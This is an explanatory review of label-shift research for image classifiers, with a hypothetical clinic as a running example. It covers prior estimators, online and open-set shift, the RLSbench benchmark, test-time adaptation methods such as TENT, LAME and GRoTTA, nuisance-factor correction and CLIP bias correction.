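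Daba, McIntosh and Mahalanobis (2023), in *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment*, simulated using a general classifier with a hundred classes at sites where only 5 to 25 of them appear, such as vehicles or aquatic animals. They estimated the priors from 20 images of each class present, by choosing the priors that best fit the confusion matrix. In one CIFAR-100 scenario, this raised accuracy from 68.3% to 80.5%, close to the 81.8% that the true priors gave. But estimates from so few images can also do harm. In another scenario, with a stronger network, they lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2%, although the true priors would have raised it to 81.8%.

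### The incremental estimator LEIP

LEIP, from April 2026, brings the comparison up to date. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with 50 random sets of priors per setting. These are their squared errors in the weights at α = 0.1, in thousandths, with 2,500 held-out images for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for MNIST:

| Test and calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
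| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, bias-corrected | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, temperature scaling | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, bias-corrected | 2.6 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

LEIP was better than EM in most settings, but the fourth row shows an exception. Its lead over EM was clear on CIFAR-10 and small on MNIST. RLLS beat both when the calibration had no bias terms, so LEIP still needs good calibration.

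Both datasets have ten classes of small, simple images, which networks usually classify correctly and with high confidence. LEIP relies on this, so these tests favour it. They do not show how well it would work on 1,000 classes or on a long-tailed training set, where EM with bias correction has failed.

Better estimates also did little to improve classification here. At α = 0.1, correcting the predictions raised accuracy slightly but lowered balanced accuracy by a wide margin. For larger α, it made no significant difference to accuracy. Theory predicts the drop in balanced accuracy. The training data were roughly balanced, so the uncorrected classifier already suited balanced accuracy, and the correction moved ambiguous images from rare classes to common ones. Zhang and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that the field needs better ways of adapting classifiers.

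### Priors that drift

In all these tests the priors change once, and the estimator then has a whole batch of images from the new population. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that such methods do not handle priors that change continuously. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) gives the example of an MRI classifier used for several months, during which the skiing season begins and ends.

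In **online label shift**, the priors can change with every image while the appearance of each class stays the same. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to treat this problem. Its method uses the fact that even a single prediction gives an unbiased estimate of the priors, meaning one that is right on average. In the clinic, the estimate from one patient is (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 114% if the classifier flags the image and (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −29% if it does not. Neither is a possible prevalence, but if the classifier flags 27% of patients, the estimates average 10%.

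A single estimate has a standard error of about 63 percentage points, so the clinic has to average over many patients. But an average over past patients describes the past. Suppose that prevalence is near 10% and rises by one point with every 100 patients:

| Patients in the average | Error from noise | Error from delay | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 points | 0.5 points | 6.4 points |
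| 430 | 3.1 points | 2.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.4 points |

The best number of patients here is about 430. If prevalence rose a tenth as fast, it would be about 2,000. The clinic doesn't know in advance how fast prevalence will rise, which is the main difficulty of the online problem.

Wu and colleagues propose two algorithms. Follow The History averages all the estimates since deployment. This works well when the priors are stable, but the average responds more slowly to change as estimates accumulate. Online gradient descent corrects the classifier with one set of priors, which it adjusts by a small step after each image to lower the estimated error rate. Larger steps let it adapt faster but make it more sensitive to noise. Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated shifts in CIFAR-10 and on a collection of research papers whose mix of subjects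 had changed over the years. Online gradient descent was more accurate on average.

They also prove that, after T images, the average error rate exceeds that of the best fixed set of priors, chosen with hindsight, by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√T. This excess is known as regret. The proof assumes that the error rate is a convex function of the priors used for the correction, which their experiments roughly support.

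The best fixed choice can be a low standard when the priors change a lot. If the clinic's prevalence is 10% for half the year and 50% for the other half, the best fixed rule is to follow the flags, which is right 83% of the time. Declaring everyone healthy in the first half and following the flags in the second would be right 87.5% of the time. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) therefore uses dynamic regret, which compares the algorithm with always making the best choice for each round. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem to tracking a changing average from noisy observations. Its method achieves the best possible dynamic regret without knowing how much the priors will drift, and in the paper's experiments it often improved accuracy by 1–3%.

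Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, model the unknown priors with a Dirichlet distribution and update it after every image using an online form of EM. The size of each update is roughly proportional to 1/c, where c is a constant that the user must choose. With a smaller c, the estimate adapts faster but is less accurate.

The tests used long-tailed training sets and measured the mismatch between estimated and true priors by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. On ImageNet, when the most common target class was 50 times as frequent as the rarest, the online method had a divergence of 0.22 and an accuracy of 52.2%. A version that uses all the images at once had a divergence of 0.18 and an accuracy of 52.8%. Plain MLLS did far worse, at 1.58 and 46.0%.

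A closer estimate of the class priors did not always improve classification. In one CIFAR-100 test, MLLS had more than twice the divergence of the new batch method but slightly higher accuracy, 63.4% against 63.3%. The difference in divergence would matter more to a clinic that wanted to know the prevalence.

The priors stayed fixed within each of Hu and Barria's test streams. The online estimate started from equal priors and settled after about 1,500 to 2,000 images on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 to 11,000 on ImageNet. These experiments measure how quickly the method recovers from a bad starting estimate. Recovering is easier than following priors that keep changing. A site that sees 50 images a day would need more than six months to collect 10,000 images.

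### Classes that were absent from training

All the estimators above require every target class to occur in the source. **Open-set label shift**, introduced in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022), drops this condition. The known classes may change in frequency but keep their appearance, and the target may also contain a new class.

*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) notes that the class proportions are not identifiable without extra assumptions. Nobody knows what the new class looks like, so any target image could belong to it. One useful assumption is that some kinds of image from the known classes never occur in the new class. Suppose 30% of healthy X-rays are so clear that no disease could produce them. If such X-rays make up 21% of the target images, we can infer that 70% of the patients are healthy without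 knowing what the other diseases look like.

The methods of Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton build on the outputs of ordinary classifiers. On partly simulated benchmarks of images, text and medical data, the methods improved target accuracy by 10–25% over general methods for data with new classes. The benchmarks guarantee that the known classes keep their appearance, an assumption the general methods do not make.

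Another solution is to collect images that belong to none of the known classes and use them to represent the missing class. Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*, combine the original classifier with a second one that separates images of known classes from foreign ones. If no real foreign images are available, images made with random noise can be used as the reference set. The method first estimates the foreign class's share of the source data, then uses an EM algorithm to estimate the target priors. It can then correct the original classifier without retraining it, as in ordinary label shift.

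The earlier clinic example shows why this can work. There, 10% of patients had the old disease and 20% had a new one that the classifier also flagged, so the estimate for the old disease was 30%. Suppose that a detector marks 80% of the reference images as foreign, and mistakenly marks 5% of images from known classes. It would mark 20% of the clinic's images, and correcting for those two rates gives the true 20% share for the new disease. If the detector's errors do not depend on whether the classifier flagged the image, the clinic can also estimate how many flagged patients have the new disease, and its estimate for the old one falls to the correct 10%.

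But this calculation assumes that the detector flags images of the new disease as often as the reference images. If the new disease looked so much like the old one that the detector flagged only 10% of its images, the clinic would estimate the new disease's share at about 1% and still put the old disease's share at 29%.

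## Experiments that change the images and the class priors together

Resampling a test set changes the class priors but leaves the look of each class alone. Outside the laboratory, both often change at once. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of patients who tested positive changed while treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus itself were changing too. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, use this example to argue for tests of **relaxed label shift**, in which the class priors can change by any amount and the images of each class change a little:

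max over y of D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε

Here D is some measure of distance between two distributions, and ε is small. Ordinary label shift is the case where ε is zero. Garg and colleagues did not measure ε for their data, because that is hard with a limited number of images. In practice, "a little" means the kind of difference found in standard benchmarks.

### Adaptation methods under changing priors

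RLSbench consists of 14 datasets, 11 of them image datasets. Each dataset has several versions that share the same classes, such as tumour slides from different hospitals, satellite photographs from different years and regions, or clip art and photographs of the same kinds of objects. Training on one version and testing on another gives 56 source-target pairs.

The class priors hardly differ between versions, so the researchers resampled the targets. They drew new priors from a Dirichlet distribution at four levels of severity and also kept the original priors. With two random draws at each level, this made 560 pairs. The Dirichlet parameters are α times the target's original class shares, so the values of α below are not comparable with those in the previous section. The researchers left the source's priors unchanged, since developers can usually choose their training data but not the data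 the classifier receives later.

On these pairs, Garg and colleagues compared 13 methods that use unlabelled target images to adapt a classifier. Some align features by training the network until its internal representations of source and target images have the same distribution. Others use self-training, in which the model labels the target images itself and then learns from these **pseudo-labels**. A last group makes small adjustments to a finished model. The team trained more than 30,000 models and tuned them using only source labels, because a deployed system would have no target labels. Choosing when to stop training by target accuracy instead changed results by about 2 percentage points on images and 8 on tabular data, so papers that tune on target labels can report gains that users would not get.

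When the priors changed little (α of 3 or more), the adaptation methods did about as well as when the priors stayed the same, and they often beat a model trained only on source data. Their accuracy dropped at α = 1 and below. At α = 0.5, the most severe level, every popular method except Noisy Student was less accurate than the source-only model. Three methods designed for simultaneous changes in images and priors were also often less accurate than that model.

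### Why aligning features fails

Methods that align features fail when the class priors differ between source and target. The classifier's predictions depend only on the features, so if the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must predict each class at the same rate in both.

The clinic's classifier flags 55% of source images. If the clinic aligned the features perfectly, the classifier would also flag 55% of target images, although only 10% of those patients are ill. Even if it flagged every ill patient, it would wrongly flag 45% of all patients. Under label shift and without alignment, it would be wrong on only 19%.

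The same reasoning gives a general limit. A classifier that is wrong on a share e of the source images predicts class shares that differ from the true source priors by at most e in total. The corresponding statement holds for the target. Since the predicted shares are the same in both, they can't be close to two sets of priors that are far apart, so

½ Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)| ≤ source error + target error

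In the clinic the left-hand side is 0.40, so after perfect alignment, a classifier that made no mistakes on the source would be wrong on at least 40% of the target.

When diseased images are rarer in the target than in the source, alignment can match the two feature distributions only by giving some healthy target images the features of diseased source images. A common version trains a second network to tell source features from target features, and trains the main network to make them indistinguishable. The second network can use the difference in disease frequency to separate them, and the main network can remove that difference only by mixing up the classes. Garg and colleagues cite two 2019 papers that had already shown this failure for adversarial methods, in theory and in experiments. RLSbench adds that self-training and lighter adjustments also perform worse under these shifts.

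### Balancing first and correcting afterwards

The repair in RLSbench has two steps and works with almost any adaptation method. Before each round of training, it balances the data by drawing equal numbers of images from each class, using the known labels for the source and the current model's predictions for the target. The adaptation method then trains on these balanced sets, so it no longer has a difference in priors to remove.

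After training, the second step estimates the target priors with a label shift estimator such as RLLS or MLLS and uses them to correct the outputs. Because the model learned from balanced data, the usual correction is just to multiply each class's probability by its estimated prior and rescale.

Neither pseudo-labelling nor estimating the class priors is guaranteed to work when the images and priors change together. Pseudo-labels are least reliable when the images have changed most, and the prior estimators assume that the images within each class have not changed. Even so, the correction often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the priors had changed a lot, and it changed accuracy by less than half a point when the priors had stayed the same.

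One likely reason is that adaptation brings the data closer to label shift. If the network learns to represent a clip-art bicycle and a photographed one in the same way, the features of each class differ less between source and target, as the estimators require. In line with this, adapted classifiers gave more accurate prior estimates on image datasets than unadapted ones.

Balancing helped every method under severe changes and made no real difference otherwise. Correcting the outputs also helped a lot under severe changes, but it slightly harmed three of the methods when the priors had barely changed, because estimates of the priors are never exact. FixMatch, a self-training method, did best on images overall when combined with both steps. On text, an unadapted model with corrected outputs did best.

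RLSbench drew its priors at random, so they were unrelated to the change in the images. In an epidemic the two are linked, because the same event changes both how many patients arrive and how ill they are. The benchmark fairly tests whether a method can handle both changes together, but a particular deployment could be easier or harder.

### Test-time adaptation and skewed streams

Most of these methods need the source data and a complete set of target images. **Test-time adaptation**, which needs neither, updates a deployed model on the unlabelled images it receives, usually one batch at a time.

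The order of the images matters as well as their overall mix. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios*, give the example of a car that meets mostly vehicles on the motorway and then many pedestrians in town. The classes might be balanced over a whole day, but almost every batch would be skewed.

The simplest form of test-time adaptation uses batch normalisation, a common component of image networks. A network computes many features of each image, called channels, and batch normalisation rescales each one:

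h′ = γ (h − μ)/σ + β

Here h is the channel's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. Normally μ and σ keep their training values after deployment, but test-time batch normalisation recomputes them on every new batch. If a new camera doubles every value in a channel, or adds a constant to it, recomputing μ and σ cancels the change exactly. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024) tested this method in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial damage such as noise and blur. At the worst level of damage, it raised accuracy from 56.5% to 79.3%.

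But the batch mean also depends on which classes are in the batch, so subtracting it reduces accuracy most for the class that fills most of the batch. Suppose that a channel averages 4 for diseased images and 0 for healthy ones. In a balanced batch the mean is 2, so after subtraction the two classes average +2 and −2, and later layers can use a positive value as a sign of disease. In a batch of only diseased images, the mean is 4, so subtraction moves their average to 0 and about half of them are classified as healthy. In a batch with 10% diseased images, the mean is 0.4, so healthy images average −0.4 instead of −2, and many of them rise above 0 and are classified as diseased.

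Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, applied test-time batch normalisation to CIFAR-10 in batches of 500 images from a single class. On uncorrupted images, it lowered accuracy from 95% to about 20%, although the images themselves had not changed. On the most heavily corrupted images, where adaptation should be most useful, accuracy fell from 59% to 17%.

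They also applied the method only up to a certain layer of the network. Most of the harm came from adapting the later layers, where the network has separated the classes and a channel may respond to just one of them. Early layers respond more to general properties such as texture and brightness, and adapting only the early layers kept some of the benefit.

Many methods go further and change the network's weights. TENT, one of the best known, adjusts γ and β so as to minimise the entropy of the predictions,

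−Σₖ f(k|x) log f(k|x)

where f(k|x) is the model's probability for class k. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and largest when it considers all classes equally likely. Minimising it makes the model more confident in whatever it already believes, right or wrong. If a batch consists mostly of cars, most updates push the network towards "car", and an image that was 55% car and 45% truck becomes a firmer "car". The next batch starts from this biased model. The loss would be zero if the model called every image a car with complete certainty, so nothing in it stops the process.

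Li and colleagues isolated this effect on blurred images from CIFAR-100. They kept μ and σ at their training values, which ruled out the problem with batch means, and minimised entropy on a stream whose class mix kept changing. The model predicted fewer and fewer classes until it assigned every image to the same one, which is known as collapse. A copy of the model that learned from a stored set of images, one per class, stayed stable on the same stream.

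### Why LAME gains from the same streams

LAME, which Boudiaf and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes only the network's outputs. It compares the features of the images in a batch and adjusts the predictions so that similar images get similar labels.

Schirmer and colleagues compared it with test-time batch normalisation on data that had changed for real. Yearbook contains school portraits from 1930 to 2013, and the task is to predict the student's recorded gender. EVIS contains pictures of vehicles and electronic products, whose designs changed between 2009 and 2020. FMoW-Time contains satellite photographs of land in 62 categories of use. ImageNetV2 is a later collection of photographs that imitates the original ImageNet test set. Each stream came either in random order or sorted by class. Accuracy is in percent:

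| Data | Unadapted | Batch norm, random order | Batch norm, sorted | LAME, random order | LAME, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 81.3 | 84.5 | 70.5 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| EVIS | 56.6 | 45.7 | 14.5 | 56.7 | 69.4 |
| FMoW-Time | 68.9 | 67.6 | 10.1 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 62.7 | 43.2 | 63.2 | 80.5 |

Sorting changes only the mix of classes within each batch, not the overall priors, but it turned a small loss on FMoW-Time into a loss of 59 points. The drop on ImageNetV2 was smaller, probably because each class has only ten images, so a batch of 64 still contained at least seven classes.

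LAME gained 14 points on the sorted FMoW-Time stream and 17 on ImageNetV2. If a batch contains a single class and the classifier is right on 70% of it, with its mistakes scattered over many other classes, the correct label is by far the most common prediction. LAME encourages similar images to take the same label, which then corrects most of the mistakes. In effect, it uses the batch's skew, much as a prior correction does, but without explicitly estimating the priors.

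In random order, LAME made almost no difference, although the images had changed just as much. Its gains therefore come from the order of the stream, not from adjusting to new images. Schirmer and colleagues propose STAD, which tracks how the typical features of each class drift over time. On FMoW-Time, STAD reached 86.3% accuracy on the sorted stream, better than LAME, but only 68.9% in random order, the same as no adaptation. On Yearbook, however, it did adjust to the new images, raising accuracy from 81.3% to 85.5% in random order, slightly more than on the sorted stream. Few real streams are perfectly sorted, so most users are unlikely to see the large gains measured on sorted data.

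LAME, which encourages similar images to receive the same label, can also amplify errors. Vianna and colleagues trained a network to detect fatty liver on ultrasound images from one hospital, where 84% of the images showed the disease, and tested it on images from another. LAME classified nearly 100% of the images correctly when the test batch contained only patients with fatty liver, but almost none when it contained only healthy patients. They suspect a bias towards the training priors. This would fit how LAME works, since if the network labels most healthy livers as fatty, LAME will change the correct labels to match the wrong ones.

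Across all the tested combinations of image damage and class mix, LAME had the worst median rank of the six options on all three datasets. The unadapted model ranked above all four existing adaptation methods on CIFAR-10 and tied with TENT, the best of the four, on ImageNet. These ranks depend on which scenarios the researchers included, but they suggest that leaving the model unadapted can be a reasonable choice when the class mix is unknown.

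### Protecting the class signal

Vianna and colleagues propose to recompute μ and σ only for channels that carry little information about the class. Before deployment, they pass the training images of one class at a time through the network and record how far each channel's statistics move:

(μ_all − μ_class)² + (σ_all − σ_class)²

A channel that changes a lot responds to that class, so it keeps its training statistics, while a channel that hardly changes can safely use statistics from the new images. The share of channels that keep their training statistics rises steadily from none in the first layer to all in the last.

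The method, Hybrid-TTN, then makes two passes over each batch. The first treats all classes as equally likely and produces provisional predictions. The second uses those predictions to estimate which classes are in the batch and gives most weight to channels that respond to them. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on single-class batches from CIFAR-10:

| Method | Undamaged images | Most damaged images |
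|---|---|---|
| Recompute all channels | −75.1 | −42.2 |
| Hybrid-TTN, first pass only | −14.1 | −1.3 |
| Hybrid-TTN | −8.0 | +3.8 |
| Hybrid-TTN with the true class mix | −7.8 | +8.1 |

Knowing the true class mix added almost nothing on undamaged images, where the provisional predictions are mostly right, and about 4 points on heavily damaged ones. The repair prevents severe failure but still loses 8 points when the images have not changed, so it is worth using only if there is good reason to think they have. It also needs access to the training data before deployment and a network with batch normalisation.

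### Learning from a balanced memory

Another way to handle a skewed batch is to have the network learn from a different one. Li and colleagues store recent images in a memory bank with a separate queue for each predicted class. When a queue is full, a new image replaces the oldest. The network learns mainly from random draws from the bank and takes μ and σ from the same draws, so learning and normalization both use a nearly balanced mix of classes whatever the stream contains.

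Balanced training leaves the model with equal class priors, which are wrong for a skewed stream. The method, GRoTTA, therefore ends with a step like LAME's that pulls the predictions for similar images together, more strongly when the batch looks more skewed. As in RLSbench, it first adapts to the images under balanced classes, then adjusts for the class mix.

They tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, one after another. The class mix came from a Dirichlet distribution and kept changing, and a smaller parameter made it more skewed. The table gives the error rate in percent:

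| Method | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.1 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 81.5 |
| Batch normalisation | 72.8 | 78.1 | 91.4 | 97.2 |
| TENT | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| LAME | 82.5 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 74.7 |
| RoTTA | 71.0 | 72.3 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| GRoTTA | 78.9 | 74.3 | 61.2 | 53.7 |

Batch normalisation beats the unadapted model under mild skew but becomes nearly useless as the skew increases. TENT collapses at every level of skew. GRoTTA's memory bank holds about 1,000 images, or one to two per class. RoTTA, an earlier method from the same group, has a much smaller bank and no output step. Li and colleagues argue that a bank that holds fewer images than there are classes creates its own skew, because the network keeps learning from only the classes it stores.

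GRoTTA improves as the skew grows, like LAME and presumably for the same reason. With the mildest skew, plain batch normalisation was 6 points better than GRoTTA. GRoTTA's bank also depends on the model's own predictions. Once the model stops predicting a class, the queue for that class receives no new images, and the network keeps learning from old ones.

### Long-tailed training data

The methods so far start from a model trained on balanced data. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) considers models trained on long-tailed data. Such a model is already biased towards the common classes, and minimising entropy strengthens that bias even when the test stream is balanced.

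Their adapter is a small extra network that changes the main network's final layer according to the class priors. Developers train it before deployment, with the main network frozen, on the same three sets of priors that SADE's experts use: the training set's priors, equal priors and the training priors in reverse order. In use, the system estimates the current priors from a running average of the model's predictions. The adapter then sets the final layer to match, while the rest of the system continues to adapt by minimising entropy.

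On CIFAR-10-C, Park and colleagues added the adapter to a system with a form of batch normalisation that tolerates skewed batches. With the order of class frequencies reversed and the most common class 50 times as frequent as the rarest, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 71.6%. Adding the adapter to TENT raised accuracy on the same test from 20.3% to 30.3%. This was still below the unadapted model's 33.9%, because even a good adjustment of the final layer cannot make up for features that batch normalisation has already damaged.

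The largest gain came on VisDA-C, where models train on computer-generated images and classify real ones. When researchers reversed the class frequencies, TENT scored 48.7% alone and 73.0% with the adapter. The average gain was 1.3 points on DomainNet, a collection of clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches whose class frequencies differ naturally.

Using the true priors instead of the estimates improved average accuracy by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.2 on ImageNet-C. These small gains do not show that the estimates were accurate. The adapter receives only a single number measuring how far the priors are skewed towards the classes that were common in training, so it cannot gain much from having the exact priors.

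### Controlling the pseudo-labels

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) proposes a more recent fix, SCALAR, which adjusts the pseudo-labels. It stores the last 1,024 predictions and adjusts them so that each class receives a chosen share of the total, with equal shares by default. The model then learns partly from the adjusted predictions.

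The adjustment is the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternates between rescaling each class so that its total matches the chosen share and rescaling each image's probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the memory holds two images, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for class A and the rest for class B. The total for A is 1.5, and an equal split would make it 1. Repeating the two steps brings the probabilities for A to 0.71 and 0.29, so the second image's predicted class changes from A to B. This is an improvement if the stream contains both classes equally, but a mistake if both images are A.

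Amar and Lindenbaum watch for collapse by tracking the effective number of classes, the exponential of the entropy of the average prediction. It equals 1,000 if the average prediction is spread evenly over 1,000 classes and 2 if it is spread evenly over two. In their experiments it fell as errors rose. Computing it requires no labels, so a deployed system could monitor it too, but it can also fall because the stream contains fewer classes.

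They built skewed streams from ImageNet-C. In the fixed version, 50 classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, so the 50 made up 84% of the images. A different 50 dominated under each kind of damage. They counted a run as collapsed if the model was afterwards wrong on more than 95% of undamaged images. The first three rows of the table use a standard system in which a slowly changing copy of the model supplies the pseudo-labels. The last three use EATA, a method that already selects reliable and varied images to learn from, and give the error on the fifth pass through the stream. All figures are error rates in percent:

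| Stream | Without SCALAR | Equal shares | True shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing 50 dominate, fast updates | 86.8 (2 of 3 runs collapsed) | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| Changing 50 dominate, medium updates | 48.3 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Changing 50 dominate, slow updates | 47.5 | 49.1 | 48.2 |
| Same 50 dominate | 78.6 (1 of 3 collapsed) | 48.7 | 43.3 |
| Only 50 present, cautious updates | 44.2 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
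| Only 50 present, aggressive updates | 76.9 (1 of 2 collapsed) | 52.9 | 37.3 |

No run with SCALAR collapsed. In another test, the number of dominant classes kept changing, and each had between 25 and 250 times as many images as the others. With aggressive updates, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs without SCALAR and in none with it. Adding SCALAR reduced the average error from 77% to 57%.

Equal shares prevented collapse even though they were badly wrong for these streams. They limit the feedback between predictions and updates, and they don't have to be accurate to do that. Using the true shares instead lowered the error by 2 points or less when the dominant classes kept changing, by 5 points when they stayed the same, and by 6 to 16 points when 950 classes were absent. In that last case, equal shares keep training the model to predict the absent classes. With cautious updates, equal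 shares made EATA worse.

The update speed mattered as much as the skew. With slow updates, the standard system never collapsed and did slightly better without SCALAR. With very fast updates, TENT collapsed in all three runs even on a balanced stream. A developer without target labels cannot easily tell which speed is too fast, and this is the best argument for a safeguard that does little harm when it is not needed. The evidence is thin because most of these comparisons use only two or three runs and all the streams are artificial.

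### Treating a nuisance factor as part of the label

All these repairs handle image changes by altering the network or its outputs as the stream arrives. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) shows that some mixed shifts become ordinary label shift if the label includes more information.

Suppose that men and women look different on a chest X-ray, and that the disease becomes more common among men and less common among women. The images of diseased patients now show more men, so p(x|y) has changed and label shift fails. But diseased men look the same as before, and so do the members of each of the other three groups. If z is the patient's sex, label shift holds for the pair (y, z):

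q(x|y, z) = p(x|y, z)

Sun and colleagues call z a nuisance factor, meaning something that affects the image but is not what the classifier should predict. They train a classifier to predict the pair, calibrate it with bias-corrected temperature scaling and run the EM algorithm on unlabelled target images to estimate q(y, z). The usual correction gives the new probability of each pair, and adding over z gives the probability of disease:

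q(y|x) = Σ_z q(y, z|x), where q(y, z|x) ∝ p(y, z|x) · q(y, z)/p(y, z)

In an invented example, half of all patients have a disease in both the source and the target. The disease is equally common in both sexes in the source, but in the target 90% of men and 10% of women have it. An X-ray clearly shows that the patient is a man but otherwise gives no evidence about the disease. His risk is 50% in the source and 90% in the target. As in the earlier example with two age groups, a correction based only on overall prevalence would change nothing, because overall prevalence is the same in both.

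The assumption resembles sparse joint shift and the conditional probability shift model, which also let the class and another variable change together. Those methods require the variable's value for every target patient, whereas here the classifier infers it from the image, so only the training data need labels for it.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with sex as the nuisance factor. They made 21 test sets, ranging from one in which every man and no woman had an effusion to one in which every woman and no man did. In every set, half of the patients had an effusion. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with an effusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen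 one without.

In one experiment, 90% of the training images showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. The unadapted classifier got steadily worse as the test sets moved away from this pattern. A classifier trained on data in which sex and disease were unrelated performed equally well on all the test sets. The adapted classifier did better than either and came close to one that used the true priors, especially when it estimated the priors from 512 images instead of 64.

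Correcting for the disease priors alone could not have produced this gain in the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how patients are ranked. That correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Correcting for disease and sex jointly changes the ranking because it raises men's odds and lowers women's, or the reverse.

The result is also a reason to doubt a common aim in this field, training classifiers to ignore nuisance factors. If a disease is more common in one sex, a classifier that ignores sex loses real information about a patient's risk. But conditions in the CheXpert test favored the method. At the extremes, sex determines the diagnosis, and a simple model can identify sex from these X-rays more reliably than it can detect an effusion. The method's advantage was largest there and shrank as sex and disease became unrelated.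 Resampling also guaranteed that each of the four groups looked the same in training and testing.

Someone has to choose the nuisance factor in advance and label it in the training data, and every combination of class and factor in the target must also occur in the source. The method could handle a change in which of several familiar X-ray machines a clinic uses most, but not a new machine, because the training data contain no images from it.

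## Zero-shot vision-language classifiers, which have no known training priors

All the corrections so far start from a classifier trained on labelled images of the classes it has to recognise. CLIP can do without them, because it learned from images and their captions. The user lists the possible classes and turns each name into a phrase, such as "a photo of a dog". One part of the network converts each phrase into a vector, and another part does the same for the image. CLIP then chooses the phrase whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image's, which is called **zero-shot classification**. It can also give probabilities:

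f(k|x) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), with sₖ = 100 · cos(image, phrase k)

Because of the factor of 100, a lead of only 0.01 in the cosine makes a class 2.7 times as probable as its rival.

### Two missing ingredients

The usual correction multiplies each probability by q(y)/p(y), but nobody knows p(y) for CLIP. Its training data are not public, and *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) points out that class frequencies would be hard to count anyway, because captions are free text rather than labels from a fixed list. Developers also have no labelled source images, so they cannot build a source confusion matrix for BBSE or calibrate the probabilities for MLLS.

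CLIP favours some classes. For example, two versions of CLIP made biased predictions for Abyssinian and Persian cats on a set of pet photographs with almost equal numbers of each breed (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *OTTER*).

Unlabelled images alone do not reveal the source priors. Suppose the clinic has lost its training data records but still has the classifier, which gives flagged patients a risk of 82% and cleared patients a risk of 11%. It now flags 27% of patients. If half of the source patients were ill, the new prevalence under label shift is 10%. But if 30% of them were ill, the classifier would have flagged 27% of the source patients too, so prevalence could still be 30%, with no shift at all.

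A few labelled target images could settle the matter. Under label shift, the source priors satisfy

p(j) = Σᵢ p(i) mᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is the average probability that the classifier gives to class j on images of class i. In the clinic, the average disease probability is 75% for diseased images and 25% for healthy ones, and only a source prior of 50% satisfies the equation. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) offers two ways to estimate CLIP's priors. One solves an equation of this form, and the other searches for the priors whose removal gives the lowest error. The 2024 paper on label-free prompts instead uses only unlabelled images, so its information about the classes has to come from the model itself.

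### Using known target priors without the source priors

OTTER, a method by Shin and colleagues, requires the target priors but not the source priors. It assigns a batch of images to classes together, maximizing the product of the probabilities of the assigned classes while giving each class the share of images set by its target prior.

Suppose one of two photographs shows a cat and the other a dog. CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so it labels both "dog". OTTER must label exactly one of them "cat". Labeling the first "cat" gives a product of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and labeling the second "cat" gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so OTTER labels the first "cat". CLIP's bias toward "dog" has no effect, because every permitted assignment contains the same number of dogs.

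Shin and colleagues prove that OTTER makes the most accurate predictions under label shift, assuming that the model is calibrated and that the most accurate predictions include each class at its true frequency. The second assumption fails in the clinic at 10% prevalence, where calling every patient healthy is right 90% of the time. OTTER would call 10% of patients ill, two thirds of them wrongly, and be right 87% of the time.

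Given the true class priors, OTTER raised CLIP's accuracy by nearly 5 points on average over 17 image datasets. Several of these datasets have the same number of images in every class, including ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.9%, and CIFAR-100, where it rose from 63.8% to 67.9%. Since the true priors are uniform in these cases, the gains come from correcting CLIP's tendency to predict some classes too often.

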